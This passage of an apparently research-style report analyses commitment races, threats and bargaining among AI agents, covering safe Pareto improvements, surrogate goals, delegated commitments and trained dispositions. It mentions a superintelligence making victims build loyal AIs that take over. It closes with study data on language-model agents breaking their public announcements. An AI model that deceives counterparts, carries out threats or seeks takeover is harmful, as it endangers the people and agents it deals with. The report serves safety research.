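Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution ought to have, and that he could not derive one from first principles. Kokotajlo agreed with much of what Yudkowsky said. He replied that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but that Yudkowsky's responder is not a consequentialist in the narrow sense that the race argument uses. He worried that people might build AIs that are consequentialists in this sense, or that an AI might pick up such habits early, before it was wise enough to drop them.

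### When neither side will listen

DiGiovanni examined these arguments in 2023 and expected that smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thought the usual reasons for confidence were poor. One of them is that clever agents will find a deal, because some available deal is better for everyone than war. That is true of any war in hindsight, but an agent that doesn't know what its rival will do may still think it worth risking war.

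Being updateless doesn't remove the gamble. If two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are again playing simultaneous Chicken. With the payoffs used here, two agents that each put the chance of a daring rival at 5% will both dare and crash, though each chose correctly given its beliefs. A more open-minded updateless agent, which can account for possibilities its earlier self never thought of, could avoid some foolish commitments. It would still have no reason to let a rival's demand influence its own.

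DiGiovanni mainly criticized the advice to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argued that this solves the problem only if nearly every capable agent does it, or if the rival chooses its own policy in response. The second condition is odd because the fair agent itself refuses to adjust to its rival, so it is unclear why the rival should be expected to adjust. The rival might use the same method against the fair agent, fighting harder the further that agent's idea of fairness is from its own. The fair agent would then have a reason to change its idea of fairness.

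On the first condition, DiGiovanni argued that even very intelligent agents looking for the best way to bargain could settle on different methods, because what works best depends on whom they bargain with, and their histories may differ. Two agents could share a decision theory and still disagree about which evidence matters or how to describe the problem. Agents may also have to bargain over something important long before they are that intelligent.

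Insisting on more than a fair share can pay even when most agents follow Yudkowsky's policy, which suggests that "nearly every" should be read strictly. Suppose that, in disputes over 10 dollars, 90% of agents follow the policy, 8% give in to any demand, and 2% insist on 6. Two agents that both insist on 6 get nothing. Insisting on 6 earns an average of just under 5 from followers and 6 from those that give in, or nearly 4.98 overall. Demanding a fair 5 earns about 4.97. Followers refuse just often enough to make insisting on 6 slightly worse than demanding 5 against them, so a few agents that give in are enough to make it more profitable overall.

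The followers can fix this by accepting the greedy demand only 80% of the time. Insisting on 6 then earns about 4.80, compared with 4.96 for the fair demand, and a follower who faces a fixed demand for 6 expects 3.20 instead of 3.33. So the policy can work even if some agents don't adopt it. But it can't discourage a rival with the wrong beliefs. A rival who thinks 30% of agents give in to any demand will still insist on 6. DiGiovanni's objection is strongest here, because agents that commit before learning about each other are the most likely to have wrong beliefs of this kind.

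*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it doesn't simulate its rival first. Both sides then demand roughly half of the pie and punish any overlap mildly. In the post's example, each claims 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so the clash destroys 6% of the pie but doesn't lead to war.

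Within days the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose one agent turns itself into a "rock with an ultimatum" before it can know whether its rival will yield. The rival might as well yield, since its policy towards such rocks had no influence on the agent's decision. But if agents make this exception, they gain by turning themselves into rocks before they can know whether their rivals will yield, which brings back the race. The author still thought that mild punishment could keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

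A commenter had replied that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, and so makes such decisions rarer. This works only if the agent making that decision has some idea of how others will respond. The author came to think that even a simple agent could have this, because a complex mind may decide by simpler rules that others can imagine. Neither showed that agents would foresee the responses often enough to matter.

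### Making conflict cheaper

If agents can't be relied on to agree about fairness, it may help to change what happens when they disagree. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements, the subject of DiGiovanni's agenda. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each one's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. They would have to agree on the odds, but not on who ought to have the territory.

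A related idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an additional goal that nobody else cares about. Its designers make it concede as much to a threat against that goal as to a threat against what they really value. An extortionist then has no reason to prefer the more harmful threat, and if bargaining fails, the damage falls on something unimportant. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models.

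*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in Chicken. In its version, if both drivers dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, but would never choose to because swerving is always better. Before playing, the drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to let the slips determine their real moves and a payment between them. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the first dares, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3.

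They arrange the other cases so that every payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. A crash on paper gives each of them −2 instead of −9, a lone swerver gets 3 instead of 1, and two swervers get 4 each. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, each driver has the same reasons for daring or swerving as before and should write down whatever it would have done without the agreement. Both can accept the agreement even if each is sure the other would have swerved.

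No such agreement exists for the Chicken game used in this report, even with side payments. When both drivers swerve, each gets 3, and their total of 6 is the highest in the game, so an agreement can't raise one driver's 3 without lowering the other's. With both 3s fixed, shrinking the gaps between payoffs would lower the darer's 4, and widening them would lower the swerver's 1.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get round this by bringing in an outsider who buys a bet on the result. In reality, the drivers always swerve. If both slips read "dare", each driver pays the outsider 13 and ends up with −10, as in a crash. If only one slip reads "dare", the outsider gets 1, and a payment between the drivers leaves them with 4 and 1. If the outsider expects each driver to write "dare" one time in twelve, the bet is worth a third of a unit. The drivers split the price and average 3 each instead of 2.83. This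 is safe only if neither driver makes other commitments before the sale, the outsider has no influence over what they write, and the price doesn't affect what they believe about each other. The drivers must also value the payments as they would value the damage from a crash, which may be hard to arrange when the crash is a war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead use programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both stuck to their original plans. If the result would be wasteful, each lists the better outcomes it would accept, and they choose one that is on both lists. Under certain assumptions about the users' beliefs, neither user loses by letting its program fall back on an outcome that gives the rival no more than the rival would have got by surrendering completely. In this report's game of Chicken, that guarantees each driver at least 1 when they would otherwise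 have crashed and got −10.

But a safety net can make people careless. If a crash gives each driver 1, daring is worth 4 − 3*p* and swerving 3 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other driver dares. Daring is now better unless the other driver is certain to dare. If both drivers adjust to this, both dare every time and get 1, much less than the 2.83 they averaged when a crash was terrible.

So the agents must bargain as though the net weren't there, and each must be able to check that the other is doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda describes two versions of this condition. In the first, an agent must demand what it would have demanded if its rival hadn't joined the scheme. In the second, it must demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded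 only 50% if it had expected a refusal, meets the first version and fails the second. The agenda leaves open which version a cautious rival would insist on.

The proofs also assume that agents commit independently, whereas in a race each hopes to influence the other by going first. They assume that agents can verify how a rival would have behaved in situations that never arose, and that a rival who stays out of the scheme won't bargain harder against those who join. Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that side payments made improvements available more often but tended to make it harder to settle on one.

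Timing also matters, because an AI that has made a crude, irrevocable threat may no longer be able to adopt any of these schemes, and a surrogate goal may work only if it comes before all other bargaining commitments. Developers could also rule such schemes out by accident. The agenda gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval, which would block a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to approve it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a first round of tests of whether current models are willing to make commitments that unwisely shut out such schemes.

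### A delay before commitments bind

Another remedy is to delay when commitments take effect. Agents could make their commitments on a shared platform, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each one arrives. Each commitment would stay provisional for a fixed period, say a minute. Before the minute is up, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, which the platform opens afterwards. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own commitment arrived later.

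Suppose Alice commits to daring one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later without seeing her commitment. Normally they would crash. On the platform, Bob can submit a sealed decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. When Alice keeps her commitment, Bob swerves. Decisions are sealed because Alice or Bob could otherwise announce a final decision early, which would start a new race to announce first. To discourage leaks, the platform lets anyone who learns a sealed decision ahead of time cancel the commitment.

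Bob could still dare, hoping that Alice will back down. But both know who came first, and Bob has a safe option that he loses nothing by taking if Alice withdraws. The result is 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Under a further rule, Bob could use the waiting time to offer Alice something better, such as a payment if both swerve. With this report's payoffs, each gets 3 when both swerve, so Bob could pay Alice 1.5, leaving her with 4.5 and himself with 1.5.

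The agents would still hurry to be first on the platform, though being a second late would no longer be disastrous. The harder problem is getting everyone to use it. An agent that can bind itself elsewhere has a strong reason to do so, unless the others refuse to recognise such commitments or penalise them. It might also hire a trusted go-between to submit its sealed decision, and then tell everyone what the decision was without giving anyone the proof needed to cancel it. A reputation for never withdrawing would have much the same effect. The platform can also timestamp only the commitments that agents submit to it, and an updateless agent doesn't need to submit any.

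## The case that learned systems are not the agents the argument describes

The race argument could be right about idealised agents and still not apply to AI systems whose behaviour comes from training. Kokotajlo himself stated this view best, in a later comment on the problem.

Kokotajlo was replying to Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory and had worked on the problem on and off since 2009. Dai suspected that there might be no neat solution, and that agents might try to win races by being as clever as they could, or mix racing with trade. Kokotajlo agreed that perhaps no simple rule, such as causal, evidential or updateless decision theory, would do well among many different agents that learn about each other and modify themselves. He thought that the top 10% of humans, and possibly even the top 90%, might outperform any such rule. If so, an agent with a messy set of learned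 habits could do better than one that follows a decision theory.

### Defences that come first

Kokotajlo called consequentialism "a repulsor state, not an attractor state". A repulsor is a state that a system leaves after the slightest nudge. An agent that chooses only by consequences, and understands how others can exploit this, has a reason to turn itself into another kind of agent. Kokotajlo added that realistic agents, biological or artificial, will not begin as consequentialists unless someone builds them that way. Evolution or learning will probably have given them some defences against exploitation.

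The claim about repulsors is not reassuring by itself, because the race in the original argument starts when consequentialists want to stop being consequentialists before their rivals do. The reply therefore depends on the dispositions agents start with. An agent that already resists bullying has less reason to rush into a drastic commitment.

People have many such defences. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo recalls a board game in which a friend announced a commitment to make him lose if he made a certain move, and he made it anyway. His friends regard such threats as part of the fun, but he suspected that most people would call this one unsportsmanlike, or even bullying. Cultures have also developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests deal with each other without rewarding exploiters, and there is a historical record of how well these ideas worked when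 cultures met. The human writing used to train language models includes much of that record.

Kokotajlo sketched a possible defence for an AI that maximises expected utility. A learned detector checks whether each plan the agent considers would amount to being exploited, and the agent drops any plan that sets it off. Rivals might find exploitative demands that the detector misses, and an oversensitive detector would make the agent turn down good deals. Kokotajlo thought these problems might be manageable. If a rival could search a detailed simulation of the agent for loopholes, an agent that knew about the simulation could treat any resulting deal as exploitation.

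He also suggested a milder commitment, in which an agent would keep learning about the world but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good way to bargain. This would let it grow wiser without first learning of a threat that might make it give in.

### How a few defended agents deter bullies

Kokotajlo pointed out that an agent has a strong incentive to bully only if it is confident its rivals are consequentialists. If many of them have defences, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and others may join forces against it in advance.

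In the game of Chicken, a small share of defended agents is enough to deter bullying. Suppose a share *d* of drivers will drive straight at anyone who has thrown out their steering wheel but swerve for anyone who hasn't, and all other drivers always swerve. A bully who throws out the wheel then averages 4 − 14*d*, compared with 3 for swerving, so bullying does better only if *d* is below 1/14. This is the same threshold as for a single driver who sometimes refuses to yield. If 20% of drivers have the defence, a bully averages 1.2.

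When a defended driver meets a bully who has already thrown out the wheel, the defended driver gets −10, while an undefended driver would get 1. If bullies can't tell the two kinds of driver apart, the defence protects everyone but only defended drivers take these losses, so a driver does better by dropping it and relying on the others. If bullies can tell, they leave defended drivers alone, and the defence benefits the drivers who have it. So an AI's defences would be most useful, and most likely to survive competition, if other agents could recognise them.

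A defence can also disappear after it has succeeded. Once no bullies are left, defended and undefended drivers both get 3 in every game, so the payoffs no longer favour the defence. An AI that picked up a dislike of bullies from human writing might lose it in later training that never included a bully.

### Does selection favour updateless agents?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, asked in 2024 whether training or competition would select for updateless agents, and gave a reason to doubt it. An updateless agent risks a great deal on its prior being right, while an agent that observes others before responding may get less but avoids the damage from clashing commitments.

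Soto compared this to betting. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly make an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten bets, but a single loss ruins the gambler, and the chance of winning all ten is only 0.6%. The Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, is to stake 20% of current wealth each time. A gambler who follows it and wins six of the ten bets ends up 22% richer. Kelly gamblers outlast those who maximise expected wealth, and Soto thought agents that keep updating might outlast updateless ones in the same way.

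Whether this holds depends on what a crash does to an agent. When only 5% of rivals in Chicken always dare, daring has a higher average payoff than looking first, as the earlier table showed. But if a crash destroyed the agent instead of subtracting 10 from its payoff, an agent that always dared would have about an 8% chance of surviving fifty games.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, usually aims for the highest average reward over many separate episodes. A crash in one episode lowers the average but doesn't carry over to the next. The comparison with Kelly betting therefore fits companies or deployed agents that can lose everything better than it fits a model in training. But selection by average payoff would still limit the number of daring agents, because agents that looked first would do better once more than one in twelve agents were daring.

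Soto left open how selection would work out in the training of a single AI or among many competing agents, but he noted that agents that respond to everything they learn may lose most of their resources to exploiters. He also thought that a superintelligence's decision theory might be largely "up for grabs". Training rewards certain rules of thumb, and an AI's decision theory may depend on which ones it learned and how it extends them to new situations. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, and he was just as doubtful that they would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

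DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, was also sceptical that selection favours agents that look beyond what their acts cause. Agents that consider only what their acts cause can also commit to resisting exploitation, which is often given as the reason the other agents would prosper. DiGiovanni added that updating on new information works well in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent would have to overcome a strong habit to ignore such information in one critical bargain, and its rivals might not believe that it would.

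These are reasons to expect fewer updateless agents, but two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource without being updateless. The race would disappear only if one of the other premises also failed.

### Rivals that don't respond

DiGiovanni objected that both Kokotajlo's defences and Yudkowsky's policy work only if would-be exploiters respond to incentives. An exploiter may instead have adopted a fixed rule of its own against accepting a fair share.

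Suppose a bully believes that 5% of drivers are defended when the true figure is 30%. It expects an average of 3.3 from throwing out the wheel, more than the 3 it would get by swerving. In fact it averages −0.2, and each defended driver it meets also gets −10.

Kokotajlo replied that this wouldn't be exploitation, because the bully gains nothing from the crash. But he accepted that the defended agent would still suffer. If enough rivals had already committed to hurting anyone who resisted, a defence might do more harm than good. DiGiovanni answered that an agent that never gives in trivially can't be exploited, and that the hard part is resisting without ending up in ruinous fights.

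By the end, DiGiovanni's and Kokotajlo's views were fairly close. DiGiovanni expected that agents would rarely commit to hurting anyone who resists, because only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would find this attractive. But he did not think anyone could be sure what misaligned AIs would want. Having little to lose does make bullying more attractive in Chicken. An agent that gets −10 from a crash gains by bullying only if fewer than one in fourteen drivers are defended, but that threshold rises to one in four if the agent gets 0 from a crash. Kokotajlo expected AIs to handle such conflicts better than people do, but he still counted the problem among his highest priorities.

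### What people would teach an AI about threats

Dai doubted that people can teach AIs to respond well to threats. He argued that many people give in to empty threats, such as the threat of hell, that many film heroes give in to villains, and that governments often negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learn from people or defer to them might do no better. They might even do worse, because future threats may be unlike anything in human history, which would make human intuitions a poor guide.

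Kokotajlo agreed that people handle threats badly, but pointed out that society mostly works anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem, because governments suppress it. He thought that if AIs as competent as people took over the world, they would most likely argue, perhaps fight a little, and then set up rules and a stable government. But in the kidnapping example, the police protect families who would otherwise pay, so AIs that learned only the families' habits would need institutions to protect them.

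Dai replied that exploitation could become much worse. Today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work and have to worry about rebellion. A superintelligence could avoid both problems by demanding that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over, which could make a single surrender permanent.

Kokotajlo conceded that AIs that defer to people would handle threats about as well as those people do. If AI led to a truly terrible conflict, he thought there was a good chance, possibly more than even, that it would happen through such AIs. He attributed another large share of the danger to people building simple consequentialists, deliberately or not. He had earlier noted that choosing only by consequences works well in single-agent tasks and in many multi-agent ones. Training on such tasks could therefore weaken the defences that a system had picked up from human writing.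 But an AI that learned from people without deferring to them could in principle become better than they are at handling threats.

### Committing by delegation

Even if no trained system would ever choose to race, people might use one to make their own commitments. A government or company can set up a machine to carry out a threat and give up the power to stop it. The threat is credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene, so anyone who wants to be believed has a reason to remove human control over the machine.

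Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea for nuclear threats in *Out of the Loop*. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help in certain ways. Different respondents read different versions of the warning. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. In all three groups, there was also some evidence, though not entirely consistent, that automating an explicit threat made it more credible or more effective. The public, but not the politicians, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

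Respondents were judging an imaginary threat, so the experiments show only that people may find an automated threat more convincing, not whether a trained model would carry one out. Real governments have also hesitated to give up control completely. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system would pass launch authority to an official in a protected bunker if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership. That official would still make the final decision.

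AI agents are not naturally good at making binding promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may lack the lasting reputation that would make its promises credible. To address this, the paper gives agents based on language models a way to make contracts with each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends commitment devices such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. These tools are meant to help agents cooperate, but they may also let agents bind themselves to threats.

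The same framework recommends that a person approve any irreversible or high-value transaction, and that important commitments include a cancellation period. Both measures would slow a race. But a commitment that its maker can still cancel puts less pressure on a rival, so a company that wants to bargain hard has a reason to omit that period. Human approval does not guarantee caution either. In an agenda for safe Pareto improvements, DiGiovanni warns that harmful commitments might come from "humans in the loop" as well as from AIs.

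People can delegate a defence too. Oesterheld and colleagues mention committing an AI agent never to give in to threats, though they prefer surrogate goals, which don't harm the other party. If one company deploys an agent that always carries out its threats and another deploys an agent that never gives in, the first agent can end up carrying out a threat against the second even though neither agent chose to commit to anything.

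Delegation thus lets people and machines satisfy different premises of the race argument. A company can think about consequences, plan years ahead and decide to commit first, while its AI only has to stick to the demand. This answers the objection that AIs are not consequentialists, at least for the side making the threat. The target still has to notice the threat and be willing to give in, and the target may be another AI.

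### Six questions about trained systems

Much of the disagreement comes down to what training actually produces. Six questions matter most.

1. *Does training commit a system to anything?* A learned refusal to give in deters bullies only if it lasts and others can recognise it. The same is true of a learned readiness to carry out threats. Economists have studied similar questions about people who bargain through delegates.

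2. *Which decision theory does training instil?* Kokotajlo's reply is strongest if trained systems don't decide by consequences alone. Researchers have begun to measure the leanings of current models.

3. *If a trained system were updateless, what would its prior be?* Its policy towards rivals would depend on how many of them it expected to give in.

4. *Does an agent with a short horizon have any reason to bind itself?* If it doesn't, its owner could still make the commitment for it.

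5. *Can a limited reasoner recognise a rival's commitment?* If it can't, threatening it is pointless, though a rival may not know that.

6. *What happens to agents that simply learn from their payoffs?* In the ultimatum game, a responder that rejects a low offer loses money at once, while any benefit comes later, if proposers learn to offer more. Whether such a responder learns to hold out or to accept almost anything may depend on which side learns faster.

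## Whether a trained disposition is a commitment

Suppose training has left a deployed model with a habit of refusing lopsided deals. The model cannot drop this habit halfway through a negotiation with another company's agent, so the habit resembles a steering wheel thrown out of the window in a game of chicken. But the commitment made by Schelling's house buyer had four features: he fixed his limit before the seller moved, made it costly to take back, let the seller see it, and chose it for its effect on the seller. A trained disposition may have only some of these features.

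### Fixed in advance

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. In that sense, every deployed model follows a policy that its developer fixed beforehand. But that policy may be to look at what a rival has done and give way whenever resisting would be worse for the model. A rival can exploit such a model by committing first, even though the model's weights are fixed. Fixed weights therefore amount to a commitment to dare only if they make the model dare even against a rival that has already committed to daring.

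Models behave very differently in the same situation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put identical copies of a model into groups in which each agent decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. With no manager and no communication, Claude agents cooperated every time, GPT-4o and Gemini agents nearly always, DeepSeek agents 64% of the time, Grok agents 16%, and Qwen agents never. A rival who knew which model it faced could have predicted much of its behavior.

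However, a model's situation includes its prompt. The operator, the business that deploys the model, can tell it to hold out for a certain price or to settle quickly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on bargaining over supply contracts, cites experiments by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially with the person the agent represented. So the behaviour a rival faces depends on both the model's training and instructions that may have been written long afterwards. In situations unlike any in training, behaviour also depends on what the training data led the model to expect.

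### Hard to revise, but for whom?

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a delegate with irreversible instructions as a device that commits whoever sent it. An AI agent fits this description only if nobody else can override it. The model can't retrain itself during a negotiation, but its operator can rewrite the prompt in seconds and tell it to accept the offer it has just refused.

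Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, takes more effort than writing a new prompt but may still take little. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used it to try to turn a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, into a strategic negotiator. A developer who can add a bargaining style this way can probably remove one too. The developer is then like the third party to the house buyer's bet, who could release the buyer from it.

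Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. The specification is a promise by the developer, who can amend it but may lose some trust by doing so. The number of users may do more to keep a disposition fixed. If a model handles millions of negotiations, its developer can't soften the model's behaviour in one without changing it in all of them, unless the developer makes a separate version. A company that runs its own private copy doesn't have this reason to leave the model unchanged.

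Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, the developer cannot recall or alter the copies people have downloaded, including any disposition trained into them. But anyone who runs a copy can fine-tune it, so open release may make the model easier for others to revise even as it makes revision harder for the developer.

The same disposition can commit an agent in one setting and not in another. An agent that closes deals in milliseconds is committed for practical purposes, because no one can intervene in time. If an agent bargains for three weeks over a factory lease and its operator reads the messages every evening, the operator can intervene, so the agent is not committed.

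### Visible to the rival

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a small ultimatum game that shows why visibility matters. The proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, or a high offer, which reverses these amounts. The responder can send a delegate. A weak delegate accepts either offer, while a tough one refuses the low offer. Suppose the delegate is an AI agent that costs nothing to use. The responder's payoffs are then as follows:

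| Responder's agent | Proposer sees which kind it is | Proposer can't see and offers low | Proposer can't see and offers high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If the proposer can see the agent's disposition, a tough agent gains the responder 4. If the proposer can't, the offer depends on what it expects. A low offer brings 5 from a weak agent and nothing from a tough one, while a high offer brings 1 from either, so the proposer offers low unless it thinks that more than 80% of agents are tough. A responder who secretly switches from a weak agent to a tough one does nothing to change that expectation. The switch costs 1 if the offer is low and gains nothing if it is high. (If proposers recognise a tough agent some of the time and otherwise offer low, toughness pays once they recognise it more than one time in five.)

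Katz (1991) showed more generally, in *Game-Playing Agents*, that secret contracts between companies and their managers or other agents leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. This holds if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent and that employer and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

In Koçkesen and Ok's game, hiring a delegate can get the responder a better offer even though the proposer cannot read the delegate's contract. The proposer can see that the responder has paid to hire a delegate. A weak delegate would only accept the low offer, which the responder could have done without paying anyone. A proposer who assumes that the responder had a reason for spending the money will therefore conclude that the delegate is tough and make a high offer. In another equilibrium, the proposer would take any delegate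 to be weak, so the responder hires nobody. Koçkesen and Ok consider this equilibrium less plausible because people seldom hire someone by mistake. Their argument also assumes that the responder can't renegotiate the contract once the game has begun.

The inference is weaker for AI agents. A company may use one just because it is cheap and fast, so the other party learns little from its arrival about how it will bargain. The other party would learn more from hearing that the company had paid for a specially trained negotiator.

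Economists have asked the same question about people's tastes. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. People in these models choose rationally given their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. A preference for punishing unfair offers can spread, even though punishing lowers people's own payoffs, if proposers recognise those who have it and offer them more. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) argued that in almost every game, a player can gain from preferences that depart somewhat from its real payoffs, because of how opponents respond.

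Preferences lose this advantage when they are hidden. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that if players can't observe each other's preferences, stable populations end up playing Nash equilibria of the original game. With Eddie Dekel, they confirmed this in a more general model in 2007. Hidden toughness therefore can't sustain an outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium of that game. Fair offers are still possible, because a high offer made to responders who would refuse a low one is already a Nash equilibrium.

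Small groups are a partial exception. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations* proves that a preference for punishing unfair offers can succeed among anonymous players if they interact in small groups. This may matter for AI because a few models could do most of the bargaining. Suppose one developer supplies 85% of the responders in the game above and makes them all tough. Proposers will learn to make high offers even if they can't tell one agent from another, so the other 15%, who are weak, will also get 5. A developer with 2% of the market would have too little influence on proposers' offers and would just lose deals.

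A rival can learn something about how an AI agent will behave. It can read the developer's specification, though training may not have produced the behaviour it describes. It can buy access to the same model and hold a thousand practice negotiations with it, which no one could do with a human opponent. With open weights, it can run these tests privately and without the developer's permission. But the operator's prompt usually stays secret, and the rival may not know whether the operator has fine-tuned its copy. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that committing through readable source code is difficult when others can't inspect all the code or when its owner can change it after the inspection, and open weights have both problems.

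### Chosen for its effect on the rival

Suppose a model tends to reject lopsided deals because it was trained on human writing full of complaints about them. Nobody instilled this tendency to win concessions, and the model would have it even without rivals. If the tendency is also hard to revise and visible to other agents, the model is committed, and those agents have good reason to make it better offers. But the model never took part in a commitment race, because it never chose between committing immediately and waiting to learn more.

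Something similar happens with people. Katz pointed out that a company may write a contract only to motivate a manager or share risk, but the contract may also, as a side effect, credibly commit the manager in dealings with other companies.

Learned agents can deadlock even if neither raced to commit first. If two companies' models have each learned to refuse any offer below 60% of what is at stake, they will never agree. How often this happens depends on how training turned out, not on either side's fear of committing second. This makes the problem easier to handle, because developers could test their models against each other before release and retrain those that deadlock without giving up an advantage they had sought.

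If a developer or operator chooses an agent's disposition for its effect on rivals, any race is between that developer or operator and its competitors. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied owners who write incentive contracts for managers in competing firms. If the firms compete by deciding how much to produce, each owner rewards extra output by more than it adds to profit, which makes the manager aggressive. If they sell different products and compete on price, each owner rewards extra output by less than it adds to profit. So an owner who chooses a delegate's preferences strategically won't always want a tougher delegate.

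In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) applied this kind of analysis to software agents that learn from repeated play. In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its own agent what its costs are, and the agents then learn how much to produce. If both firms report honestly, each earns a profit of 1/36, which we can scale to 100. If only one firm understates its cost, as 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 112.5. This is its Stackelberg payoff, although neither firm has seen the other's report. But the rival has the same incentive to understate its cost. When each firm's report is the best response to the other's, both report a cost of 2/5 and each firm's profit falls to 72.

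Only the firms plan strategically in this example. The software agents neither commit nor race. They adjust to each other's output and, as Kolumbus and Nisan emphasise, have no theory of what the other agent is thinking.

Kolumbus and Nisan let the firms choose their reports at the same time. If one firm can instead fix its report first and let the other see it, the same formulas give 1/3 as the first firm's best report and 5/12 as the second firm's best response.

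| Costs reported by firm 1 and firm 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 100 | 100 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 (only firm 1 misreports) | 112.5 | 56 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 (each the best answer to the other) | 72 | 72 |
| 1/3 and 5/12 (firm 1 first, firm 2 answers) | 75 | 50 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 (both act as if first) | 44 | 44 |

Each firm would rather be first than second, but if both rush to fix a report of 1/3 without checking the other's, both do worse than if they had come second. This is a commitment race, though much milder than Chicken. It depends on the reports being hard to change. If firms could edit them every night, they would soon drift back to 2/5 and earn 72 each. Because models are easy to revise, a race between developers is less likely, and a model's own dispositions are less binding.

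A disposition can also spread because of its effect on rivals, without anyone planning it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* builds on Robert Frank's suggestion that moral feelings evolved because they help commit people to acts that would otherwise be irrational. Companies may select for stubbornness in much the same way if they keep the models that get them good terms and replace the others. This could fill the market with stubborn agents that then clash, but it isn't a race either, since nobody is looking ahead and hurrying to commit first.

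### What an announcement is worth

An agent whose disposition is hard to see might say what it will do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on language models keep to such statements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move publicly after seeing any earlier announcements, and then chose its real move in private. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty, but after each round the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. They also rated how far they trusted each other, and these ratings went into their next prompt.

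Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of model and game. When all five agents used the same model, they broke their announcements at these rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (the bill is split equally, which rewards expensive orders) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar (going out is fun only if under half the group goes) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
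| Tragedy of the Commons (too large a total catch empties the lake) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (someone must bear a cost or everyone loses more) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods (a shared pool rewards those who don't contribute) | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link (the reward depends on the lowest effort) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

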